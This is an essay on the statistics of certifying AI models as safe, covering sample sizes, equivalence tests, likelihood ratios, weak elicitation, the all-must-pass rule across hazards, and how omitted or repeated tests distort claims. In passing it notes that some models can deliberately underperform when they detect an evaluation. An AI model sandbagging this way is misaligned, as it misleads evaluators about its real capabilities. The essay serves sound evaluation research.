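Testers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The reader can't estimate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

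### Whether safety takes more data than danger

The biostatistician Irwin Bross addressed this problem in a 1985 journal article, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard*. Two years later, Steven Millard made the same comparison in the same journal, in *Proof of Safety vs. Proof of Hazard*. Beasley and Tamura, who write about drug side effects, also distinguish the sample size needed to infer that an effect occurs from the one needed to infer that it does not.

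Showing that a model is safe can take many more trials than showing that it is dangerous. Suppose the limit on harmful responses is 1%, and one model's rate is 10%, ten times the limit, while another's is 0.1%, a tenth of it. A tester wants at least an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion about each, with alpha at 0.05. For the dangerous model, 29 trials are enough, with an alarm at two harmful responses. For the safe model, the tester needs 473 trials and can allow at most one harmful response. Requiring no harmful responses in 299 trials would take fewer trials, but a model this safe would pass only 74% of the time, short of the 80% target.

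Showing safety takes 16 times as many trials here as showing danger because the rate of harm can be at most one percentage point below the 1% limit. In 29 trials, the dangerous model produces about three harmful responses on average, ten times as many as a model at the limit. But to show that harm is rarer than 1%, a tester has to run enough trials for a model at the limit to produce several harmful responses on average. With fewer trials, it would not be surprising for a model at the limit to produce none.

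Reversing the null doesn't cost anything by itself. For a comparison of average scores between two groups, the approximate number of observations needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\beta$ is the accepted chance of failing to reject a false null, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect or rule out. If $\delta$ and both error rates are the same, proving hazard and proving safety take the same number.

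In practice, claims of danger and claims of safety seldom need the same sample size. Someone looking for danger can plan to detect a large effect, while someone claiming safety has to rule out the smallest effect that matters, and halving the effect size $\delta$ quadruples the required sample. Researchers also commonly accept a 20% chance of missing a hazard but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Lowering the chance of a miss to 5% as well takes 75% more observations.

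### Equivalence tests for human uplift

In an uplift trial, some people succeed without AI, so a tester can't simply wait for a run of clean trials. The usual method is an equivalence test, which asks whether the difference between two groups is small enough to ignore. The tester chooses a margin $\Delta$ before the study and tests two null hypotheses about the true difference $\theta$:

$$H_0^{+}: \theta \ge \Delta \qquad\qquad H_0^{-}: \theta \le -\Delta$$

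The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) tests two hypotheses, that the difference is $-\Delta$ or lower and that it is $\Delta$ or higher. If the data reject both, the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The procedure's P value is the larger of the two, and each test can use the full alpha of 0.05 because equivalence requires both rejections. The result is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits within the margins. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.

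For dangerous capabilities, usually only the upper margin matters, because an AI that makes novices worse at growing a virus is not a biological hazard. A test that checks only one margin is called a non-inferiority test. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes it as a test of whether a new product is "not unacceptably worse" than one already in use. In an uplift trial, "worse" means more helpful to an attacker.

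The margin largely determines the size of the trial. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 500 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling, by the usual approximation. Ruling out a fivefold increase takes about 95 in each group. The margin also needs to be tighter for a single step than for the whole task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of five independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 5.4.

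An equivalence test also prevents the opposite mistake, where a large study makes a trivial effect look alarming. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials. With that much data, even an effect too small to matter would differ significantly from chance. The study used two one-sided tests and reported the tightest margin the data supported, which removes the need to defend a particular margin.

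A bound that comes from the data can be too wide to be useful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, calls such figures exclusion bounds and does not treat them as declarations of equivalence. It classifies a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any margin a researcher could defend. A developer could likewise publish the largest uplift that its data fail to exclude and let readers compare it with their own limit.

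Vaccaro and colleagues want equivalence tests for every non-significant uplift result, with policy-relevant bounds that researchers set beforehand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether uplift studies should test hypotheses at all. It argues that the context varies too much for statistical power to make sense, and that researchers should instead collect detailed measurements at key points in the work. It adds that regulators do not currently use these studies for go/no-go decisions. Detailed measurements do help explain how AI assists people, and Hong and colleagues learned a good deal from tracking individual steps. But a developer whose framework ties safeguards to a threshold is making a go/no-go decision, and can't base it on a description that puts no limit on the uplift.

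### What a clean result is worth

Significance tests give a yes or no at a fixed alpha. Kaur asks instead how far a result should move someone's beliefs. Take two hypotheses about a model. If it is dangerous, its harm rate is $p$, and if it is acceptable, the rate is a fraction $r$ of that. Kaur mostly sets $r$ to one half, because developers often report halving a harm rate. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean sheet, meaning $n$ independent trials without a harmful response, it is

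$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 trials. With that many trials and a dangerous rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still put the probability of danger at 44%. At a dangerous rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%.

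A single harmful response in the 520 trials has a likelihood ratio of

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}$$

One might expect one observed failure always to outweigh a clean sheet. Kaur shows that it does not. For small rates, the two results are equally strong in opposite directions when $\Lambda_0 \Lambda_1 = 1$, which happens at approximately

$$p^{\times} = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

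This crossing rate is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 trials and about 7 in a million for 100,000 trials. At rates above it, a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure, and the reverse is true at lower rates. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 520 trials. Numbers below 1 favour the acceptable hypothesis, and the further a number is from 1 as a ratio, the stronger the evidence.

| Harm rate if dangerous | Odds of danger after a clean sheet multiply by | Odds of danger after one harmful response multiply by |
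|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur's main example, in which no failures at a 1% rate carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, is less dramatic than it sounds because both results favour the acceptable hypothesis. A dangerous model would produce about five harmful responses in 520 trials and an acceptable one about 2.6, so seeing only one also suggests that the model is acceptable. The two results favour opposite hypotheses, with no failures the stronger evidence, only between the crossing rate and twice that rate, as in the 0.2% row.

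The comparison also assumes that half the dangerous rate is acceptable. Kaur treats existence claims separately because one sound example nearly settles them, while finding no examples in a benchmark of rare events hardly changes the odds.

How small the likelihood ratio should be depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the dangerous rate is 1%, 92,097 if it is one in 10,000, and 921,028 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur assumes a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials, and concludes that for hazards as rare as one in 100,000, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

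Kaur then compared eight existing test suites with these requirements, assuming the same harm rates for all. Kaur first asked whether each suite could detect that one model's harm rate was half of another's. When the higher rate was 1%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 relevant prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. AdvBench had 22.6%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

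These percentages describe a comparison between two models, which is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful responses. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate when no response is harmful. None is large enough to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and a model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a harmful response 59.4% of the time. These figures account only for sample size. More prompts would not make XSTest or SafetyBench a better test of dangerous behaviour, because XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

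### Tests too weak to find the hazard

A sample size calculation assumes that the test can reveal the hazard. Senn (1993), in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*, examined this assumption in drug trials meant to show that a new treatment is equivalent to an existing one. Senn calls a trial competent if it can detect a difference where one exists. Even researchers who study earlier trials and plan carefully may enrol the wrong patients or miss some condition that matters. The most convincing proof that a trial could have found a difference is that it found one, so a trial that finds no difference lacks that proof.

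Translated to AI testing, let $b$ be the prior probability that a model lacks the hazard, and $c$ the probability that the test would be competent to find the hazard if it were there. Assume that an incompetent test raises the alarm no more often on a hazardous model than on a harmless one. As a competent test becomes perfectly sensitive, the probability that the model is harmless after a result with no alarm approaches

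$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-c)}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both 50%, this is two-thirds, and more trials cannot raise it. Reaching 95% from even odds requires about 95% confidence in the test beforehand. Doubts about the test have much less effect on what we can conclude from an alarm. In Senn's example, with a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of a real difference after a positive result approaches 91% if competence is in doubt and 95% if it is certain.

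When an AI test can't detect a hazard, the usual reason is weak elicitation. Under the rule of 299 clean trials, a model at the 1% limit should pass only 5% of the time. If there is an even chance that the prompts and tools are too poor to bring out the hazard at all, it passes 52.5% of the time. Doubling the number of trials only reduces this to 50.1%, because poor elicitation affects all of them together. In a small example of weak elicitation, a token limit kept GPT-5.5 from reliably solving one of AISI's cyber exercises.

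Making danger the null hypothesis does not solve this problem. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the results would be surprising from a hazardous model if the test could expose the hazard, but the tester has to assume that it could. In Senn's view, "no amount of mathematical juggling" can remove the difference between finding that treatments differ and finding that they are the same. Poor measurement tends to make a superiority trial miss the effect its sponsor wants, but it may make an equivalence trial appear to succeed. Similarly, a developer who hopes for a clean result has little incentive to find the prompts that would best expose a hazard.

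Drug researchers have a partial remedy. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends adding a placebo group when it is doubtful whether a trial can tell an effective drug from an ineffective one. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial has shown it can detect such a difference. The counterpart in AI testing is a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur asks testers to run the same procedure on it and report how often they find the hazard.

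The tester also needs to know how often the procedure raises an alarm on an acceptable model. In Kaur's invented example, a red-teaming campaign (an organised attempt to make a model misbehave) finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign without a finding divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, as would about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a finding if the dangerous failure rate is one in 1,000. If the campaign instead found harm in 85% of acceptable models, five campaigns without a finding would together be weaker evidence of safety than that single one. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even when an expert tries 100 prompts and adapts each to the last response.

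A positive control can make a test procedure look more sensitive than it is. The reference model's capabilities may be easier to elicit than those of the model under test, and some models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

The biology trial could detect some kinds of help from AI. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and the only training in using AI was a four-hour course before the trial. Hong and colleagues say their study may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and they warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

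### From tested cases to untested ones

Even a competent test with thousands of clean trials covers only the kind of input its designers chose. Kaur compared the prompts in the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But a bound on the harm rate for one set of prompts doesn't limit the rate for another set unless the tester has some reason to link the two.

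Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out when such a link is enough. They first consider average performance across several environments, such as different groups of users. If the environments have nothing in common, a tester has to sample each one, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of environments. If they overlap, the tester can draw one shared set of cases and reweight the results for each environment, giving more weight to cases that are common there. To estimate the average harm rate in all $k$ environments to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, it is enough to run a number of tests on the order of

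$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(k/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $V$ measures how badly the best shared set of cases fits the environment it fits worst. When $V$ is small, going from ten environments to 1,000 requires relatively few extra tests. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works, but the tester has to know what the environments look like, which is hard to know for future misuse.

A worst-case claim, such as "This model never gives dangerous instructions", covers every possible input. Wu and colleagues prove that finite testing can't certify such claims without further knowledge of the model. Their proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on one randomly placed block of consecutive inputs. Until a test lands in the block, both systems give the same answers, so even a tester who adapts each question to earlier answers gets no hint of where to look.

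An input of 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion possible values. If a million of them cause failure, a tester who runs 270,000 random tests has about a three in four chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the rule of three would correctly put the average failure rate below about one in 90,000. That limit might be adequate for accidental failures in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds the failing inputs can use them every time.

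Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are simple networks of logical operations, and expect it to hold for neural networks too. They also give an exception, parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain digits of the input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a system computes some parity function, a system that computes the wrong one has less than a one in a million chance of answering 20 random inputs correctly. So few tests can certify the system on every input only because a system of this type, if it is wrong at all, is wrong on half of them.

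## Why a claim of safety needs every test to pass

A sound test of one hazard supports a claim about that hazard alone. A safety claim covers a list of hazards, so a tester who has tested each one still needs a rule for combining the results. Manufacturers had this problem long before AI developers did. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (published in 1982), uses upholstery fabric as an example. Industry standards of the time set nine requirements, including that the fabric bear a pull of 50 pounds, survive 15,000 cycles of abrasion, shrink by no more than 5%, keep its colour in water and light, and pass a flammability test. A buyer wants fabric that meets all nine, because extra strength doesn't make up for burning easily.

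Berger's rule is to test each requirement separately at the same alpha and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. This is the all-must-pass rule. Its null hypothesis is a null of danger, namely that the fabric fails to meet at least one requirement. *Hypothesis Testing*, a textbook chapter from Purdue University, writes this out for two requirements, a mean breaking strength $\theta_1$ above 50 pounds and a probability $\theta_2$ above 0.95 of passing a flammability test:

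$$H_0: \theta_1 \le 50 \text{ or } \theta_2 \le 0.95 \qquad\qquad H_1: \theta_1 > 50 \text{ and } \theta_2 > 0.95$$

In quality control, the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a bad product, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good one. For an AI model, the consumer's risk is the chance of missing a hazard. The producer's risk is the chance that a safe model is not certified, which is a false alarm if the developer then treats the model as hazardous.

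### Why 5% on each test gives 5% overall

Suppose there are $m$ hazards, and each has a test that a model passes with probability at most $\alpha$ if its rate of harm is at or above the limit. Now take any unsafe model. It has at least one hazard at or above its limit. Call that hazard $j$. The tester doesn't need to know which one it is. To get a certificate the model has to pass every test, so it has to pass test $j$, and therefore

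$$P(\text{passes all } m \text{ tests}) \;\le\; P(\text{passes test } j) \;\le\; \alpha$$

The proof works because passing all the tests can't be more likely than passing any one of them. This is true however the tests are correlated, so the proof doesn't assume they are independent. It also needs no correction for the number of tests, because each extra test only gives an unsafe model another way to fail.

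Berger suspected that such a simple rule was not new, but found no description of it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. The rule is very convenient because the tester needs only a valid test of each measurement, not a joint model of them all. Some of the nine fabric measurements are continuous, others are counts, and several are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to build. It would also be very hard to build one for an AI model's hacking score, its refusal rate on chemistry questions and the result of a laboratory trial with novices.

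Berger also showed that the consumer's risk reaches its maximum, $\alpha$, when the product just misses the standard on one requirement and is far better than necessary on all the others. A fabric with one slight fault is harder to catch than a fabric with many, because it will pass eight of the nine tests and only the remaining test can reject it.

If a model at the limit on all 20 hazards has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is $0.05^{20}$, or about one in $10^{26}$. This figure doesn't apply to a model that is dangerous only in chemistry. That model has a high chance of passing the other 19 tests, as it should, because it has none of those hazards.

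Someone who believed the multiplied figure could run very few trials. Suppose the limit on the rate of harmful responses is 1%. To hold the multiplied figure at 5%, each test would need to stop a hazardous model only 14% of the time, and requiring 15 clean trials per hazard would achieve that. A model with one hazard at the limit would then be certified 86% of the time.

For the same reason, the consumer's risk of a whole suite is that of its weakest test. If poor elicitation lets a hazardous model pass the chemistry test 30% of the time, the guaranteed upper limit on the suite's risk is also 30%, even if the other 19 tests are excellent.

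In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) apply the rule to updates of AI models. An update can raise the average score and still make the model worse on one "slice", such as a language or a group of customers. They want to release an update only if, on every slice, it is worse than the existing model by no more than a set tolerance. In their simulation, a harmful update slightly exceeds the tolerance on one slice and improves all the others, which is close to Berger's worst case. The table gives the share of 20,000 simulated trials in which each rule released the harmful update, with 512 observations per slice.

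| Rule for releasing the update | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slice shows significant harm, with alpha divided by the number of slices | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| The measured change is within the tolerance on every slice | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Every slice passes its own test at 0.05 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Every slice passes its own test, with alpha divided by the number of slices | 2.9% | 0.26% | 0.05% |

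The rule in the top row takes safety as its null hypothesis, so the correction makes a bad release more likely as the number of slices grows. The all-must-pass rule, with each test at an uncorrected 0.05, keeps the chance of a bad release below its 5% limit throughout. This also held when the simulated slices shared half or all of their examples, as the proof implies.

### The safe model's chance of passing

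Under the all-must-pass rule, adding tests is a problem for the developer because it makes a safe model more likely to fail. Suppose a developer tests for 20 hazards, each with a limit of 1% harmful responses, and requires 299 clean trials for each. A model at the limit on one hazard and harmless on the rest passes about 5% of the time. A model that gives a harmful response only once in 10,000 trials on every hazard, a hundredth of the limit, passes any one test 97% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all 20 only 55% of the time.

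A developer who applies a Bonferroni correction out of habit makes this worse. Dividing alpha by 20 gives 0.0025, which requires 597 clean trials per hazard, twice as many as before. The consumer's risk falls from 5%, which already met the stated target, to 0.25%. The safe model's chance of passing falls from 55% to 30%, so the developer rejects most of the models that deserve approval.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) deals with the same problem at Spotify. The company releases a change to its app only if no "guardrail" measure, such as minutes of podcast listening, gets worse by more than a set margin. The paper proves that when only one test has to pass, the tester must correct alpha but not power, whereas when every test has to pass, the tester must raise the power of each test but need not correct alpha. Ten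 independent tests with the conventional 80% power have a joint power of less than 11%, and 20 such tests have about 1%.

The correction for power has the same form as Bonferroni's. To give a safe product an 80% chance of passing all 20 tests, the tester divides the permitted 20% failure rate by 20, which leaves 1% per test, and designs each test for 99% power. For a comparison of average scores, each test then requires about 2.55 times as many observations as it would at 80% power. Making up for a corrected alpha in a danger claim requires somewhat fewer, 2.15 times as many.

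When the tests count harmful responses, the developer can also increase statistical power by allowing a few of them, provided it sets the number beforehand. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 473 trials if one harmful response is allowed, as calculated earlier, and 773 if three are allowed. The table compares these rules for 20 independent hazards.

| Rule for each hazard | Trials in all | Model with one hazard at 1% and no others passes | Model with every rate at 1 in 10,000 passes | Model with every rate at 1 in 1,000 passes |
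|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, none harmful | 5,980 | 5% | 55% | 0.25% |
| 597 trials, none harmful (Bonferroni) | 11,940 | 0.25% | 30% | under 0.01% |
| 473 trials, at most one harmful | 9,460 | 5% | 98% | 18% |
| 773 trials, at most three harmful | 15,460 | 5% | over 99.9% | 85% |

Moving from 299 trials to 473 raises the safest model's chance of passing from 55% to 98% without changing the consumer's risk. The Bonferroni version needs even more trials and approves fewer than a third of such models. But the last column shows that a model at a tenth of the limit on every hazard almost never gets a certificate under the simplest rule, even though it is safe by the developer's own definition.

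Zhang, Wu and Qian ran into this problem outside simulation, with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated the ten digits as slices and allowed accuracy to fall by up to three percentage points on each. Some of the proposed updates were more accurate on average than the existing network, but none passed because each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples. The procedure therefore kept the existing network in every run.

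Berger used a theorem that Erich Lehmann proved in 1952 to show that, under somewhat stricter conditions, no sensible rule with the same consumer's risk approves more safe products than the rule that every test must pass. A rule is sensible in this sense if better measurements can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that more powerful tests exist without that restriction, but they can lead to counterintuitive inferences. Such a rule might certify one model and refuse another whose results were at least as good on every hazard. I doubt that any regulator would accept it, even if it were more powerful.

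### Whether the risk adds up across hazards

If each of 20 tests misses a hazard 5% of the time, there seem to be 20 chances for a hazard to go undetected. This worry is correct in one sense, so the proof doesn't fully resolve it.

Suppose that each of 20 hazards has a 5% chance of being present before testing, independently of the others. Suppose also that a model with a given hazard passes the test for it 5% of the time, and a model without it always passes. For a single hazard, the probability that it is present after a pass is

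$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.05}{0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.0026$$

or 0.26%. If a model passes all 20 tests, the probability that at least one hazard has slipped through is $1-(1-0.0026)^{20}$, or about 5%. So the risk that remains in a certified model does grow with the number of hazards, and in this case it is almost 20 times as large.

Of 1,000 such models, about 358 have none of the hazards, and all of these pass. The other 642 have at least one hazard, and about 19 of them, or 3%, pass. This is within the all-must-pass rule's guarantee that no more than 5% of unsafe models will get a certificate. Someone who holds a certificate wants to know what share of certified models are unsafe, which is 19 out of 377, or 5%.

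These two figures are similar only by coincidence. With 100 hazards instead of 20, only 0.2% of unsafe models pass, but 23% of the models that pass are unsafe. Almost every model in that example has at least one hazard, so the number of safe models that pass is also very small.

The proof therefore limits how often the procedure will certify an unsafe model. The calculation with prior probabilities gives the chance that a particular model is unsafe, given that it passed. Zhang, Wu and Qian say explicitly that their guarantee is about the procedure and is not a probability for the model in hand. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a tool that checks an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. Its guarantee likewise limits the chance that the agent acts and causes harm, but not the share of permitted actions that are harmful.

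The second figure grows because each hazard on the list is assumed to bring its own 5% risk, not because testing adds risk. Before any tests, the probability that the model has at least one of the 20 hazards is 64%, and clean results bring it down to 5%. If experts instead put the probability of at least one hazard at 5% for the whole list, spread evenly over the 20, the risk after all the tests come back clean is about 0.26%, the same as for a single hazard that starts at 5%.

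A regulator may still want the remaining risk for the whole list to be as low as 0.26% when every hazard has a 5% prior. Each test can then pass a hazardous model only about 0.25% of the time, which is the level a Bonferroni correction would set. This is a legitimate reason for stricter tests, but how strict each test should be depends on how likely its hazard was to begin with, and the number of tests is a poor substitute for that probability. A hazard that experts think has an even chance of being present needs a much stricter test than one they consider remote, but a Bonferroni correction sets the same error rate for both.

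### A joint certificate or a list of cleared hazards

Two recent proposals for AI testing do correct for the number of criteria. In the 2026 workshop paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi take danger as the null hypothesis. They derive exact tests for whether $k$ successes in $n$ trials are few enough to conclude that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. They also derive a sequential procedure that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For testing $m$ capabilities at once, they propose the Bonferroni and Simes corrections.

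Whether the tester needs to correct for multiple tests depends on what the developer wants to claim. For a joint certificate, which states that every capability is below its threshold, Berger proved that the tester can keep alpha at 0.05 for each test. But suppose a model passes 18 of 20 tests, so it gets no certificate, and the developer wants to announce that it has cleared those 18 hazards. If the model were in fact at the limit on all 20 and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one wrong entry on the list would be 64%, the same as the chance of at least one false alarm in a suite of 20. The developer needs a correction to hold the chance of a wrong entry to 5%.

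According to *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021), the main drawback of the all-must-pass rule is that it gives one overall decision and none about the separate parts. Adjusted tests do give separate decisions, but they have less power. In one simulation with three weakly correlated outcomes, the all-must-pass rule reached the joint conclusion 48% of the time, while adjusted tests supported all three outcomes 23% of the time. With strongly correlated outcomes, the figures were 67% and 58%.

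The all-must-pass rule can certify a model that Bonferroni and Holm would not clear on any hazard. If a model produces no harmful responses in 299 trials on each of 20 hazards, every P value is 0.0495. Each is below 0.05, so the model passes under the all-must-pass rule. Bonferroni and Holm clear no hazards unless the smallest P value is at or below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20.

The basic Simes correction compares the ordered P values with the same limits as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and rejects the null that all the hazards are present. Rejecting that null supports only the conclusion that at least one hazard is absent, which is too weak to be a safety claim. A stepwise version, Hochberg's procedure, is more useful. It begins with the largest P value and clears every hazard if that value is at or below alpha. Otherwise it compares the next largest with $\alpha/2$, and so on.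 In the example with 20 clean sheets, it clears all 20 hazards, in agreement with the joint certificate, and it can still clear some hazards when other tests fail. Unlike Berger's rule, it depends on an assumption about how the tests are related, but independence or a common form of positive dependence is enough.

A developer may also make no safety claim about the whole list. If it uses the chemistry result only to decide on chemistry safeguards, the claim concerns one hazard under Rubin's distinction, and alpha can stay at 0.05.

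| What the developer claims after 20 tests | Error to keep below 5% | Alpha for each test |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 hazards are below their limits | Certifying a model that has any of them | 0.05 |
| One named hazard is below its limit | Clearing that hazard wrongly | 0.05 |
| Every hazard on a partial list is below its limit | Putting any hazard on the list wrongly | 0.0025 (Bonferroni) |
| At least one hazard is above its limit | Raising any false alarm | 0.0025 (Bonferroni) |

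Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. An unnecessary correction for multiple tests would reduce that power further.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework of eight criteria that a medical AI system must meet before hospitals rely on it. One criterion is that trivial differences in how a hospital encodes its records should change the system's decision for fewer than 5% of patients. Another limits how much the system's accuracy may vary between patient groups. A system passes a criterion if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if the whole interval lies on the other side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The framework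 then applies Holm's procedure across the eight criteria.

Bellibatlu and colleagues use the Holm correction even though a system must meet every criterion. They explain that, without it, the chance of at least one false failure would exceed 5%. A single false failure would be enough to support the claim that the system has at least one defect, so the correction suits their purpose of guarding against false alarms. It also does little harm to patients, because a result that no longer counts as a failure becomes inconclusive, not a pass, so the correction doesn't make approval easier.

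Their appendix is less clear about what a small P value means. For each of the eight criteria, it lists a null hypothesis that the system is dangerous, so a small P value should count in the system's favour. In their worked example, however, P values below 0.001 accompany failures on two criteria and passes on three others. Anyone who borrows the method should first settle which null hypothesis each criterion's P value refers to.

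The framework's results show why a system should have to meet each criterion separately. On 99,492 hospital records of diabetic patients, changes in encoding altered only 0.04% of decisions, far below the 5% limit. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served patient groups was 0.262 on a standard measure of accuracy, more than five times the limit, and the stability of the decisions does not make up for that gap.

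A developer needs to correct for multiple testing when it tests several versions of a model and will release any that passes, because each version is another chance to certify something unsafe. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of searches. Dividing alpha by the number of candidates reduced this to 3%. The divisor is 100 even if each candidate faces 20 tests, because requiring every test to pass already limits each harmful candidate's chance of passing to alpha. The developer can avoid the correction by choosing one version on separate data and certifying only that one. It can also fix an order in advance, test each version at the full alpha and stop at the first failure.

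*CIVeX* makes the same distinction for a tool that checks an agent's actions before they change a computer system. Any of several causal models might describe that system, and it is unknown which one does. If the tool allows an action only when it looks harmless under every model, and the true model is among them, the tool needs no correction for testing several models. If it allowed any action that looked harmless under at least one model, it would have to divide alpha by the number of models.

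### Hazards outside the list

The proof starts with an unsafe model and picks a hazard whose test the model must fail for the certificate to be refused. If nobody tested for the model's only hazard, the proof sets no upper limit on the consumer's risk for that model. Zhang, Wu and Qian therefore exclude undiscovered slices from their guarantee. They also exclude later changes in how people use the model.

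The result also depends on how the developer groups the hazards into tests. Suppose it pools all 20 hazards into one test and sets a limit of 1% on the average rate of harmful responses. A model that gives harmful responses to 10% of chemistry requests and to no others has an average of 0.5%, so it passes.

Requiring every test to pass also gives developers a reason to test for fewer hazards. If each test requires 299 clean trials, a model that shows each hazard once in 10,000 trials on average has a 55% chance of passing 20 tests and a 74% chance of passing ten. Dropping ten hazards therefore makes approval easier and halves the cost of testing, and the developer can still truthfully quote a consumer's risk of 5% for the remaining hazards. But if each of the 20 hazards had a 5% chance of being present before testing, the model has a 42% chance of having at least one of them after ten clean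 tests, compared with 5% after 20.

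## How selective reporting and repeated testing distort each claim

A developer can also drop a hazard from the list after seeing the model fail the test for it. Selective reporting means publishing some of the tests, runs or settings tried and omitting others because of their results. Optional stopping means deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far. A developer does both if it repeats a failed test until the model passes and then publishes only the last run.

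The error rates given so far apply when testers fix the number of tests and trials beforehand and readers see every result. Breaking either condition distorts claims of danger and claims of safety by different amounts, and readers need different information to correct each one.

### Leaving out results

Suppose someone runs 20 tests on a harmless model, gets one alarm with a P value of 0.03, and publishes only that test. A reader will think that chance produces such a result 3% of the time, but across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one P value that low is 46%, and the chance of at least one below 0.05 is 64%. A reader who learns that there were 20 tests can multiply the P value by 20, which is a form of the Bonferroni correction, and dismiss the alarm without seeing the 19 clean results.

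Selective reporting is harder to correct for in a safety claim than in a danger claim. A model that is at the limit for chemistry and has none of the other 19 hazards has at most a 5% chance of getting a safety certificate if the developer reports every test. If the developer leaves out the chemistry test whenever the model fails it, the chance rises to nearly 100%. Knowing that there were 20 tests doesn't help the reader much without the missing result.

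A stricter alpha doesn't help either. The table gives the chance of certifying this model, assuming that it always passes the other 19 tests.

| What the developer does | Alpha of 0.05 per test | Alpha of 0.0025 per test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every test once and reports them all | 5% | 0.25% |
| Repeats a failed test, up to five runs in all, and keeps a pass | 23% | 1.2% |
| Leaves out the failed test | 100% | 100% |

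Alpha sets how often the model passes the chemistry test, so it has no effect once the developer removes that test from the report. A regulator who suspected omissions and demanded a lower alpha would only make approval harder for developers that report everything.

### Repeating a test until the model passes

The 23% in the table is the chance of at least one error in five runs that each carry a 5% risk, or $1-0.95^5$. A lower alpha does help here, provided the developer says how many runs it allowed. With an alpha of 0.01 per run, the total risk over five runs is about 5%, but each run then needs 459 clean trials instead of 299.

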